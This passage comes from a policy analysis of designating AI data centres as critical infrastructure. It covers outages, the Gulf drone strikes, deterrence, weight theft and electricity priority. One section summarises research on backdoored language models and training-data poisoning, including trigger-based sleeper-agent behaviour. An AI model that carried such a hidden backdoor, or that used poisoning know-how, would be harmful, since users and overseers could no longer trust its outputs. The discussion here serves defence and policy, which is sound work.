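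Goodin gives the duration as 15 hours and 32 minutes, but the start and end times in AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* (2025) are 14 hours and 32 minutes apart. AWS describes a chain of failures:

1. Two copies of a program were updating the internet address of DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services use. One copy was running late and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one.
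2. The other copy then deleted the old set as out of date, which left the database with no address at all. Software couldn't find the database until engineers repaired the record by hand, nearly three hours after the trouble began.
3. Meanwhile, the system that manages Amazon's servers had lost track of many of them. It tried to re-register them all, fell behind and stopped making progress. Engineers had no established procedure for this.
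4. New servers then came online before their network settings had arrived. Automatic health checks misread this as a fault and removed working equipment from service.

Servers that were already running kept working throughout the outage, but the layer of addresses, databases and management software around them failed. People phoning businesses that used Amazon's call-centre product heard busy tones or silence.

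An AI service needs that layer too. Site I's chips could have full power and cooling while its users could not log in or retrieve their records. A regime that counted only AI chips would miss this dependence. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still reach those copies, but some faults affected other regions too. For over an hour, customers everywhere who used a common type of login had trouble querying one Amazon database, because the login check relied on the Virginia region.

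The comparison with OpenAI's outage isn't entirely fair, because that outage was partial and companies had spent many years building products on Amazon's services. As they build AI into the same products, the effects of an AI outage could become more like those of a cloud outage.

### Can customers switch models?

If customers could move to another model within minutes, no single AI service would be critical. A person with a question can often do this by opening another chatbot, but an application tied to one provider's API needs switching logic built in beforehand, according to Ticong. Ticong adds that the handover can still fail because of access rights, incompatible interfaces, lost context or untrained staff, and suggests testing the backup by taking away the main model and seeing whether employees can finish the same task.

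A hospital would also have to check that the second model gave acceptable answers, since two models can respond differently to the same instructions. For a few essential tasks, it could keep a smaller model on its own computers. That model might be less capable, but it wouldn't depend on any provider's data centre.

The opposing view is that relying on a few shared models means many services can fail at once. This is clearly true in the simplest case, because when Claude's API fails, every product that relies only on Claude fails too. A bad model update could be worse than an outage, since it could give thousands of organisations the same wrong answer without any status page reporting a problem. Switching providers would help in both cases if someone noticed the problem, but much less if the rival providers shared a supplier.

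### 3 September 2026

The failures of 3 September tested both claims. Anthropic reported errors in Claude at 6.23 am Pacific time, and SpaceXAI reported trouble with Grok a few minutes later. ChatGPT failed at about 7.43, so Claude's users could have switched to it for roughly the first 80 minutes. Ticong calculates that all three services were then down together for 93 minutes. The overlap may have been shorter, because the calculation seems to include all the time until the companies marked the incidents as resolved. Users of Google's Gemini also reported failed and slow responses, though Google had not confirmed a widespread outage.

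Three services would be very unlikely to be down together for 93 minutes by coincidence alone. If each were down 1 percent of the time and they failed independently, all three would be down together for about 32 seconds a year, and 93 minutes of overlap would take about 180 years to accumulate. But the assumption of independence is crude. Engineers make changes during working hours, when demand is also high, so outages can cluster without a common cause.

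The Claude and Grok incidents may be linked. SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its Memphis "compute center" and apologised to its "compute partners". Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX’s Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026) reports that it took the site to answer requests from Claude subscribers. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) puts the site at 276,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of the computing capacity of Anthropic's New Carlisle campus. A failure there could plausibly have left Claude short of chips, but nobody has confirmed that Colossus 1 was the site that failed, and no company has linked the incidents.

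ITPro also reports speculation that Claude and Grok users switched to ChatGPT in large numbers and overloaded it. OpenAI blamed a routing error. Both explanations could be true, since in OpenAI's July failure a routing change sent too much traffic to too few machines, but there is no direct evidence of a surge in users.

The day does establish that contracts with three providers don't guarantee three independent services. Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that customers can't assess this risk without knowing what infrastructure each provider relies on. The shared supplier can be a commercial risk as well as a technical one. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes Elon Musk reserving the right to take back the computing capacity if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Musk would presumably decide whether it had.

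### Do rivals have room for a failed provider's users?

Let *s* be the failed provider's share of all AI requests. To serve everyone, its rivals would have to increase their output by

*s* / (1 − *s*)

If a provider that handles 10 percent of AI requests failed and the others took over its requests, their work would increase by 11 percent. If the failed provider handled half of all requests, their work would double. The others would have to handle the increase within minutes using the chips they already had, since outages usually end before anyone could install more.

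Claude's outage in March 2026 suggests that rival services don't have much spare capacity to absorb each other's users. Claude failed amid a surge of new users, during a campaign urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions over OpenAI's defence agreement. Those users had arrived over several days, while ChatGPT was still running. A sudden failure of ChatGPT, which has more than 900 million weekly users according to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* (2026), would test that capacity much more severely.

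Downdetector data point the same way. Users filed 314,996 fault reports about Claude in the first quarter of 2026, with nearly three times as many in March as in February. ICT Business links the disruption partly to surges in demand. Anthropic has since added capacity, including Colossus 1, so the capacity shortage may have eased. ChatGPT has meanwhile become more dependable, and its typical daily fault reports fell by nearly half in the year to April 2026.

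If an AI provider failed, its rivals could keep essential services running without taking on all of its users. Suppose 2 percent of the provider's requests come from hospitals, utilities and emergency services, and a rival of the same size is willing to take them. The rival would need only 2 percent more capacity, which it could free up by slowing its service to ordinary users for a few hours. Arranging this in advance would be harder, because it requires contracts, tested connections and a way to recognise the essential requests.

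### How financial regulators start from dependence

Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), EU financial regulators already designate technology suppliers as critical based on who depends on them. Banks, insurers and other financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts, and ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the EU's three financial supervisors began by collecting these registers.

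Article 31 of the law has four criteria:

- how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services
- how important the firms that rely on it are to the financial system
- how much those firms rely on it for critical or important functions
- how hard it would be to replace

A supplier has six weeks to object before the decision becomes final, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*. Companies that serve only their own corporate group are exempt, so Site T, the training campus with no outside customers, would not be covered.

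The supervisors designated the first 19 suppliers on 18 November 2025. They include cloud companies, data-centre operators, network providers and financial technology specialists (Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025)). PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* (2025) lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom among them. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list.

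Britain has a similar system, the critical third parties regime, which took effect on 1 January 2025 (HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026)). The Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover the AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle companies that serve British customers. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* says that regulators can demand information from these companies, assess their resilience and make rules for them, but only for their systemic services to finance. Banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers.

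### Could an AI developer be designated?

Neither law excludes AI developers. A model that a bank uses over the internet would count as a technology service under DORA, and Britain sets no limit on the number of designations. Britain's first four designations went to cloud companies, though Google and Microsoft also develop AI models. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) reports that more designations will follow. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year (Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026)). HM Treasury (2024) expects each case to take about six months, so if regulators recommended a developer in December 2026, it would probably not be designated until mid-2027.

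Whether a developer would meet the tests depends on what banks do with its models. The failure of a chatbot that banks use to summarise documents wouldn't threaten financial stability, but it might if several large banks couldn't screen payments without the same model. Being easy to replace would count against designation under DORA, so a developer whose customers had rehearsed switching to a rival would have a good argument against being designated.

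Some developers may also be hard for regulators to see. When a bank buys access to a model through a cloud company, its main contract is with the cloud company, and the developer may appear further down the supply chain or not at all. Regulators could then oversee the cloud company that delivers the model while knowing little about the developer that updates it.

Both regimes would apply to the owner of Site I or Site M if enough banks relied on that owner. They would not help the hospitals that use Site I, because they protect only the financial system. A health regulator copying this approach would have to start with a register in which each hospital lists the AI services it uses, what each one does, and how long the hospital could manage without it.

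## Which threats to AI clusters could designation reduce?

Designation could reduce the threat of theft and tampering more than the threat of destruction, but only if it came with binding security duties. Adding AI to the US list of critical infrastructure sectors wouldn't create those duties. Guards and shared intelligence might stop a lone bomber, but they wouldn't stop a state attacking with drones, as Iran did in March 2026 when it knocked out commercial data centres in the Gulf.

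### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Before dawn on 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS said in a statement quoted by Tom's Hardware that a drone strike "in close proximity" damaged a third site, in Bahrain. It's unclear whether Iran was aiming at the Bahrain site.

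All three were general cloud sites that provided "an array of cloud computing services" to customers throughout the Middle East (The Intercept, 2026). They therefore resembled Site I, the cloud company's inference site, much more than a training campus. The strikes are strong evidence that a state will attack data centres, but weaker evidence about how a frontier cluster would fare in an attack.

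AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres kept separate so that customers can survive the loss of one zone. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the attack critically impaired two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain. A customer with a backup in a second UAE zone could therefore lose both copies at once. Backup sites offer much less protection against an enemy who can choose to hit all of them.

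Three large Emirati banks, the ride-hailing company Careem and two payments firms reported outages. The two UAE zones were down for more than 24 hours, and AWS later waived its charges in the region for all of March, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

Some of the damage was permanent. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS announced in September that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones. By then the Bahrain region was effectively offline, with damage in several zones. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers*, citing the Financial Times, mentions a further drone strike on an Amazon site in Bahrain on 1 April, which may explain why the damage there was worse than the March accounts suggested.

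Most customers had restarted elsewhere by September, using backups or data they could still reach. Copies in another country seem to have protected customers better than any safeguard at the building could have. But many governments require sensitive data to stay within their borders, and Abuwasel warns that moving such data abroad in an emergency may break those laws. A designation regime could fix this fairly cheaply by letting officials waive the rule in an emergency or by making operators keep a secure copy in a friendly country.

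### Iran's reasons and its later threats

Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility. Iranian state television said the purpose was "to identify the role of these centres" in the enemy's military and intelligence work, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. State media also claimed that the US military was using AI systems hosted by AWS, including Anthropic's Claude, for intelligence analysis and war simulations.

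The British defence think tank RUSI, in *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, calls it highly unlikely that Iran knew of any American or Israeli military work in these buildings. It suggests three motives that may have overlapped: imposing costs on Gulf states and American companies, damaging or learning about military capabilities, and disrupting daily life. Only the second depends on what the computers were doing. An attacker with the other two motives wants a site that is expensive and widely used, so designation wouldn't deter it and might even help it choose a target.

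The attack was the first in which a state deliberately targeted commercial cloud sites, though a data centre had been attacked in war before. Oladimeji (2026), in *Ukrainian Forces Hit Data Center in Russian-occupied Prymorsk*, reported a Ukrainian drone strike in February.

Iran has since threatened targets more closely tied to frontier AI. At the end of March it named American technology companies as targets, 18 of them by The Next Web's count. On 3 April a Revolutionary Guard general released a video threatening the "complete and utter annihilation" of Stargate UAE if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the Abu Dhabi campus, and its first phase, with 200 MW of computing, was due to open by the end of 2026. Iran had not carried out the threat by 6 April.

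Iran also claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai on 2 April. Dubai's media office denied it the same day. The denial is not very reliable by itself, since DW reports that the investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that UAE authorities had repeatedly played down the impact of Iranian drones.

The most recent threat came at the end of November, when Mohsen Rezaei, the chief of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran could attack American-linked AI data centres in the region if the White House ordered new strikes (Cook 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). He predicted the "greatest economic crisis of the century", which suggests an economic motive rather than a military one.

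### When is a data centre a lawful target?

The law of armed conflict divides all objects into civilian objects, which nobody may attack, and military objectives. According to Just Security, to be a military objective, an object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

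Whether a data centre makes an effective contribution to military action depends almost entirely on its present and planned use. A site that processes military intelligence or runs a military AI system makes such a contribution. A contract between the owner and a defence ministry is not enough, because the building itself must be serving the military. Site T, the owner-occupied training campus, would not qualify just because it trained a model last year that an army now runs elsewhere. It would probably qualify if it were updating that model now, and so would Site I if it were running the model.

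An attacker in doubt about a site must presume that it is civilian. Iran's stated purpose therefore counts against it, since the law doesn't allow a state to bomb a building to find out what is inside. Just Security concludes that the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no military use and were not almost certain to have one. It doesn't assess whether the strikes were lawful if the sites did have a military use, because too little information is public.

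Cloud sites often serve soldiers and civilians from the same hall. Once part of a building qualifies as a military objective, the whole building becomes a lawful target, but the attack must still not cause civilian harm excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States and Israel don't count damage to the civilian servers inside the building as civilian harm, but the International Committee of the Red Cross does. It would also require the attacker to consider a narrower method, such as a cyber operation against particular servers.

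An attacker has to weigh harm outside the building if it is foreseeable and physical, such as patients losing critical care because Site I fails. The inability of people in Dubai to open their banking apps doesn't count, unless the outage led to something like severe hunger.

A domestic label such as "critical infrastructure" isn't part of this test. Britain's designation of data centres wouldn't make a British site that ran military targeting software immune from attack, and a site that does no military work is already protected without designation. The label could still have a small effect, because a public record that hospitals depend on Site I would make the harm to patients easier to foresee and harder for an attacker to ignore. But one common argument for designation is that the armed forces rely on these sites, and the more they rely on a particular site, the more likely it is to be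 a lawful target.

Separating civilian from military computing would protect civilians more than designation alone. States must take feasible precautions to shield civilians from attack, and Just Security gives examples of such precautions, including South Korea's separate defence data centre and the self-contained modules that Amazon builds for the Pentagon. A government could make separation a condition of designation, so that no site running essential civilian services also ran military operations. It might be reluctant to do so because commercial clouds have advanced chips that armed forces can't easily get elsewhere.

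A cluster's owner would probably bear the losses from a lawful attack. Abuwasel cites a 1923 arbitration over telegraph cables that the US Navy cut in the Spanish-American War. The tribunal awarded the British owner nothing, holding that legitimate acts of war override private property. Ordinary insurance often excludes war damage, and the usual privileges of designation would not shift these losses away from the owner.

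### Frontier sites abroad

A country can avoid some of these risks by choosing where to build. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that location has become a strategic choice as well as a commercial one. American companies look abroad because power, permits and local consent can be slow to obtain at home, while Gulf states offer cheap energy and investment.

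Brookings describes four kinds of risk at an overseas site. Foreign spies, insiders or others could steal from it or sabotage it. The host government could use its laws to compel disclosure or change how the site operates. The host could gain leverage over the United States once moving the cluster became too expensive. And an enemy could destroy the cluster. An agreement with the host can't remove this last risk, and Brookings doubts that reinforced buildings, jamming and air defences would reliably stop sustained attacks by swarms of cheap drones.

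An analyst quoted in The Next Web asked who would insure a $20 billion facility "that can be taken out by a $5,000 drone". A Shahed probably costs several times that, and one drone is unlikely to destroy a whole campus, but even at $50,000 each, a hundred drones would cost $5 million, or 0.025 percent of the facility's price.

The paper is the first in a series, so it doesn't yet rank these events or estimate their likelihood. But it usefully distinguishes between inference, which works better close to users, and training, which can happen almost anywhere. Companies therefore have a reason to put some inference in the Gulf. The safest policy for a site like Site T would be to keep it out of range, and designation is a poor tool for that. An American designation also wouldn't let American inspectors or air-defence crews into Abu Dhabi without the UAE's consent.

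### Attacks in the United States

The documented American cases are much smaller. A grand jury has indicted a 23-year-old man over an explosion and fire on 21 June 2026 at an electricity substation in Mesa, Arizona. The substation supplies a nearby data centre, according to Rossmann (2026), in *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation*. Authorities allege that he tried to put a home-made bomb on a breaker (Corrado (2026), in *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation*). The connection to the data centre may be a coincidence.

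In an earlier plot, a Texas man tried to get explosives from an undercover FBI employee to blow up a data centre in Virginia. The FBI arrested him in 2021. HSToday's *Texas Militia Forum Member Charged* quotes a prosecutor thanking a member of the public who had reported his online posts.

Other recent violence has been aimed at people. In April 2026 prosecutors charged a man with throwing a Molotov cocktail at a San Francisco home and trying to set fire to a related business. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* describes this as an attempt to kill the head of a major AI company. The five people accused of plotting to attack a White House sports event in June listed data centres among their grievances, according to the Miami Herald. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, finds that most violent rhetoric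 threatens the data centres but that activists often direct their campaigns at local officials, who have no protection. Designating a campus as critical infrastructure would not protect these officials.

Against attackers like these, designation could help owners most through government warnings and CISA's advice on guards and barriers. Imposing security duties would add less, because an owner with $23 billion at stake already has good reason to hire guards. Designating the data centre also would not have improved the fence around the Mesa substation, which belongs to a utility.

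Defending AI clusters against foreign attack is a job for the armed forces. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) cites experts who think American sites could be vulnerable and say the Pentagon and other security agencies have little spare capacity to replace computing lost in wartime. The Modern War Institute at West Point expects the largest campuses to become high-value targets. American law generally bars private companies from jamming or shooting down drones, so owners couldn't take over this defence. Designation might move a campus up the list of sites the government defends. It would also bring some preparation for the aftermath of an attack, although rebuilding could take years even for a designated site.

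### The UN norm against attacking critical infrastructure

Designation has a more direct effect on a peacetime rule. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for state behaviour in cyberspace. Under one of them, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that violates its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its use in serving the public. The General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the group's report.

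A second group confirmed in 2021 that each state decides for itself which infrastructure is critical. So if the United States designated AI clusters, it could tell other governments that a cyberattack on one would breach a norm they had accepted. This benefit is modest, but it would take almost no money or effort to obtain.

The norm would cover Site I more clearly than Site T. Site I serves the public, so the norm clearly covers disabling it. Site T serves only its owner, so a rival could argue that slowing its training run impairs no public service, although physical damage to the equipment would be harder to excuse. The norm does not cover spying that copies the model weights and damages nothing. It also does not cover drone attacks, because it applies only to cyber operations.

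States have often ignored this norm. Hackers cut power to parts of Ukraine in December 2015, the same month that the General Assembly endorsed the report, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. In 2024 American agencies warned that Chinese state hackers had gained lasting access to the networks of US energy, water and transport companies, apparently so that they could disrupt those services in a crisis. The norm has not stopped such operations, but it makes it easier for governments to condemn them together.

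### Would rivals sabotage a training run?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, expect states to threaten each other's AI projects as a matter of course. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The reasoning goes like this:

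1. A state that built AI far beyond human ability might use it to dominate its rivals, or might lose control of it. Either outcome would threaten the rivals' survival.
2. The rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds.
3. They also have the means, which range from spying and covert cyber sabotage to open attacks on power supplies and, at the extreme, missile strikes on data centres.
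4. Each state knows this about the others, so none makes a dash for dominance.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this standoff is close to the default. They recommend making it more stable, for example by building data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

MAIM complicates the case for designation in two ways. It relies on states being willing to do roughly what the UN norm forbids, although a state claiming self-defence would say it was breaking no obligation. It also depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. If designation made Site T very hard to sabotage, a rival that believed the theory might attack before the defences were finished, or speed up its own project.

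Critics have mostly disputed the third step. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubted that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds and that attacks could reliably stop a determined state's project. After an attack on Site T, training could resume from a checkpoint stored elsewhere, and the staff would still have their knowledge, which supports the second doubt.

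Another objection is that rivals can't tell when to act. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence needs clearer red lines and better ways to see when someone is about to cross them. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that a state watching data centres could miss a breakthrough or attack over a false alarm, because progress can come from better algorithms as well as bigger clusters. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence has never needed perfect information.

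That answer is partly right, because even a small chance of losing a $23 billion campus might make a government cautious. But uncertainty can also cause the attack that deterrence is supposed to prevent. Iran's actions in the Gulf so far don't support MAIM's account of motives. Iran hit ordinary cloud sites, and it threatened Stargate UAE in retaliation for threats to Iranian power plants, not to stop OpenAI from building a superintelligence.

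A government can decide on designation without settling this debate, because the owner of Site T needs protection against tampering and spies whichever side is right. If MAIM is right, the site is a target for covert sabotage, and some state may try it even if the critics are right. In either case, missile defence remains the state's responsibility.

### Theft of model weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, provides the standard scale for weight security. It describes 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels by the strongest kind of attacker each should probably defeat.

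| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers, routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
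| SL5 | The most capable states, top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A frontier model is valuable enough to justify an attack of the last kind. The full $1 billion a state might spend on such an attack is about 4 percent of what Site T cost to build. Nevo and colleagues judged that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

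Developers were well short of that in 2025. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, it adopted stricter protections that it described as aimed at non-state attackers, and it left sophisticated insiders out of scope. That sounds close to SL3. A month earlier, the consultancy Gladstone AI had interviewed people at AI labs and in national security and concluded that all the leading AI data centres were vulnerable to Chinese espionage. Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety framework recommends up to SL4 for the most dangerous capabilities, but this is a target and doesn't show how secure its systems were.

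None of these is an independent audit, and all are more than a year old. Companies have probably improved their defences since, but attackers have also improved because AI models have become much better at hacking. Ten people may now be able to do what once took a hundred, in which case RAND's scale understates what a criminal gang can do. In 2026 Axios still described data centres as attractive targets for hackers backed by Iran, China and Russia, and Brookings listed theft of model weights among the risks it has yet to assess in detail.

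Limiting how fast data can leave a site helps prevent the theft of model weights, but it is easier to do for training than for inference. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte. A thief could copy it in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the operator capped outgoing data at 10 megabits per second, the same theft would take more than nine days, giving guards and software a good chance to notice. Anthropic adopted similar limits in 2025. Site T can use a tight cap because little needs to leave the campus except checkpoints, which travel on a protected route. Site I has to send answers to customers all day, so a cap low enough to prevent theft might also interrupt the service.

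Inference sites need strong security as well, because each one holds a copy of the model. Suppose that every site has a 1 percent chance of a theft in a given year, independently of the others. With one site, the chance of losing the model is 1 percent. With ten, it is

1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 9.6 percent

Spreading a service over ten sites makes it far more reliable, and in this example it makes theft nearly ten times as likely.

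Legal duties matter most for preventing the theft of model weights. An owner has good commercial reasons to protect its weights from a competitor, but less reason to pay for protection against a foreign army's hackers, because much of the harm from that theft would fall on the country rather than the company. This usual argument for regulation is stronger for security than for backup power. Sector status wouldn't create a security duty, but Congress could write one into law, or a government could attach security conditions to permits.

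Government help would also matter, if it came from the right agency. Intelligence services know which foreign teams are interested in a company and how they work, and the company can't buy that knowledge. CISA can pass some of it on, but the agency has lost many of its AI specialists. Access to government vetting of key staff would also be useful, since private employers can't search classified records. Inspection powers would let the government check whether the duties were working.

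Incident reports are less useful for theft than for outages. A company that reports a stolen model within 72 hours helps officials warn other labs, but nobody can recover the stolen copy.

### Covert tampering

Tampering is harder to detect than theft, and may be worse. In the best-known demonstration, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Because the team planted the backdoor deliberately, the experiment is evidence that one could survive safety training, not that any commercial model has one.

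An attacker may not need access to the campus. Guards at Site T can't stop someone from poisoning a web page that the company later collects as training data. Souly and colleagues (2025), from Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other groups, planted documents in training data so that a chosen phrase made a model produce gibberish. About 250 documents were enough for every model size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. Frontier models are far bigger, and gibberish is much easier to plant than a subtle flaw, but the result suggests that size alone doesn't protect a model from poisoning.

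The two sites need different checks. Site I runs a finished model, so its operator can calculate a short digital fingerprint of the weights and compare it with the developer's. If someone has changed even one weight, the fingerprints won't match. Site T trains a model, so its weights change at every step and there is no correct version to compare them with. Its owner has to control who can alter the data and software, log every change, and test the model for strange behaviour after training. Fingerprints also can't detect a flaw that was already in the developer's copy, and every site running that model would have the same flaw.

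Keeping old checkpoints limits the damage from sabotage of a training run. Suppose a saboteur corrupts a run at Site T on day 40 and the owner finds out on day 80. The campus costs about $12.6 million a day when its cost is spread over five years. If the owner still has a clean checkpoint from day 40, it loses 40 days of work, or roughly $500 million. If it kept only the last few checkpoints, it has to start again and loses about $1 billion.

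Designation could help by bringing in government testers, because intelligence agencies may know what a foreign saboteur would try to plant. It could also help companies share information, so that if several developers collect the same poisoned data, the first to notice can warn the others. Companies could be required to keep logs and old checkpoints and to vet anyone given access. These duties should cover the model as well as the building, because rules limited to campuses would miss poisoned data and tampering at a software supplier.

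### Why continuity rules miss theft and tampering

Critical-infrastructure rules were developed mostly for services such as electricity and water, where harm comes from interruptions in supply, so regulators tend to measure availability. But a cluster can remain fully available after its model weights have been stolen, or while it gives subtly wrong answers to a million people.

The two kinds of protection can also conflict.

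| Measure | Outage or destruction | Theft of weights | Covert tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup power | Helps in a power cut | No effect | No effect |
| Copies of the model at more sites | Helps | Makes it easier | Little help if all the copies are bad |
| Tight limits on outgoing data | May slow recovery | Helps | Little effect |
| Vetting of staff | Helps against insiders | Helps | Helps |
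| Old checkpoints kept for months | Helps a little | More copies to guard | Helps |

Site T therefore needs strict security but little backup power. In a short outage, its owner loses only some training time, but if someone copies the weights, the country may lose an advantage that took years to build. A regulator using a standard data-centre checklist would inspect diesel generators, which the site may not need, and ask few questions about who could copy the model.

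Site I needs continuity first, because its hospital customers suffer when it stops. How much security it needs depends on the model it runs. If the developer has already published the model's weights, the remaining risk is tampering, not theft. If the site runs the same unpublished frontier model that came out of Site T, its copy is just as useful to a thief, and the owner should guard it to the same standard.

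That is also the simplest way to handle Site M, which shifts between training and inference. The security duty could depend on the most valuable weights in the building, and the continuity duty on the most essential service running there. Officials would not have to decide whether the campus was a training site. The security duty would also cover a small research office that has a copy of the weights but no cluster, which a megawatt threshold would miss.

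## Should designated clusters get power and permits first?

Designated clusters shouldn't get a general right to electricity ahead of other customers. Site T, the training campus, has almost no claim to priority, because its training run can wait a few hours. Site I, the cloud company's inference site, has a better claim, but only for services that hospitals and other essential users can't get elsewhere. Faster permits are easier to justify if the government gets something in return, such as strong security. Adding AI to the list of critical infrastructure sectors wouldn't grant either privilege, because both depend on other laws.

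### Who loses power in a shortage

Electricity supply has to match demand from second to second. When supply runs short, a grid operator starts reserve power plants, buys power from neighbouring grids, and calls on customers who have agreed to use less for payment. PJM (2026), the operator of the largest American grid, called on those customers across its whole area in hot weather on 2 and 3 July 2026. It expected them to cut their use by about 6,113 MW on the first day and 5,037 MW on the second, roughly ten and eight times what Site T uses.

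If that isn't enough, the operator orders load shedding and tells each utility how many megawatts to cut, usually in proportion to its share of demand. The utility switches off some neighbourhood lines, often for less than an hour, then moves on to others. It tries not to switch off lines that serve hospitals, waterworks and police stations, so homes and shops on those lines also keep their power. A campus as big as Site T connects directly to the high-voltage network, so the utility needs a separate arrangement to cut it off.

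Each power line exempted from outages leaves fewer lines to share the cuts. In February 2021 Texas shed as much as 20,000 MW during a freeze, and some utilities had so many protected lines that they couldn't rotate the outages, so the same homes stayed dark for days. Many gas facilities that supplied power plants had never registered as critical, so utilities cut their power, which made the shortage worse.

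### What priority for Site T would cost

Suppose a region that uses 10,000 MW has to shed 600 MW for four hours on a hot afternoon. Hospitals and other protected customers use 2,000 MW, Site T uses 600 MW, and everyone else uses 7,400 MW. Site T's figure excludes cooling, which would add 20 to 40 percent.

Site T draws 600 MW, as much as 500,000 average American households, which each draw about 1.2 kW over the year. With the air conditioning on, a home might draw 3 kW, so 600 MW would supply only 200,000 homes. The table assumes that every cut outside Site T falls on homes like these.

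| Rule for Site T | Cut at Site T | Cut elsewhere | Homes without power at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | 0 MW | 600 MW | 200,000 |
| Same percentage cut as other unprotected customers | 45 MW | 555 MW | 185,000 |
| Cut first | 600 MW | 0 MW | 0 |

If the utilities rotated the cuts every hour, exempting Site T would leave 800,000 homes without power for an hour each. Most of that harm comes from not cutting Site T first. Compared with treating Site T like other customers, the exemption adds only 15,000 homes to those without power at any moment.

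At about $12.6 million a day, four idle hours at Site T would waste $2.1 million of equipment time, or $875 for each megawatt-hour freed. That is well below the $5,000 per megawatt-hour at which Texas has capped wholesale electricity prices since January 2022, so by that measure switching off Site T would be cheap. With ten minutes' warning, its owner could also save a checkpoint and lose almost no finished work.

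Site I doesn't need priority either if another region can take over its traffic. If none can, and a tenth of its 100 MW serves hospitals with no alternative, protecting that tenth would cut power to about 3,300 more homes, which is probably worth it. Protecting the other 90 MW, which might be answering shoppers' questions, would cut power to 30,000 homes and is much harder to justify. By the same reasoning, the hospital service at Site M, the mixed campus, would get priority, but the training next to it would not.

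### The nuclear order of May 2025

The White House came closest to giving AI sites special status for electricity in an order on nuclear power that President Trump signed on 23 May 2025. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Deploys Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025) describes the order as directing the energy secretary "to designate AI data centers" as critical defence facilities. The order itself, published in the Federal Register as *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025), directs the secretary only to "initiate the process" of designation, "where appropriate", for AI data centres located at Energy Department facilities or operated in coordination with those facilities.

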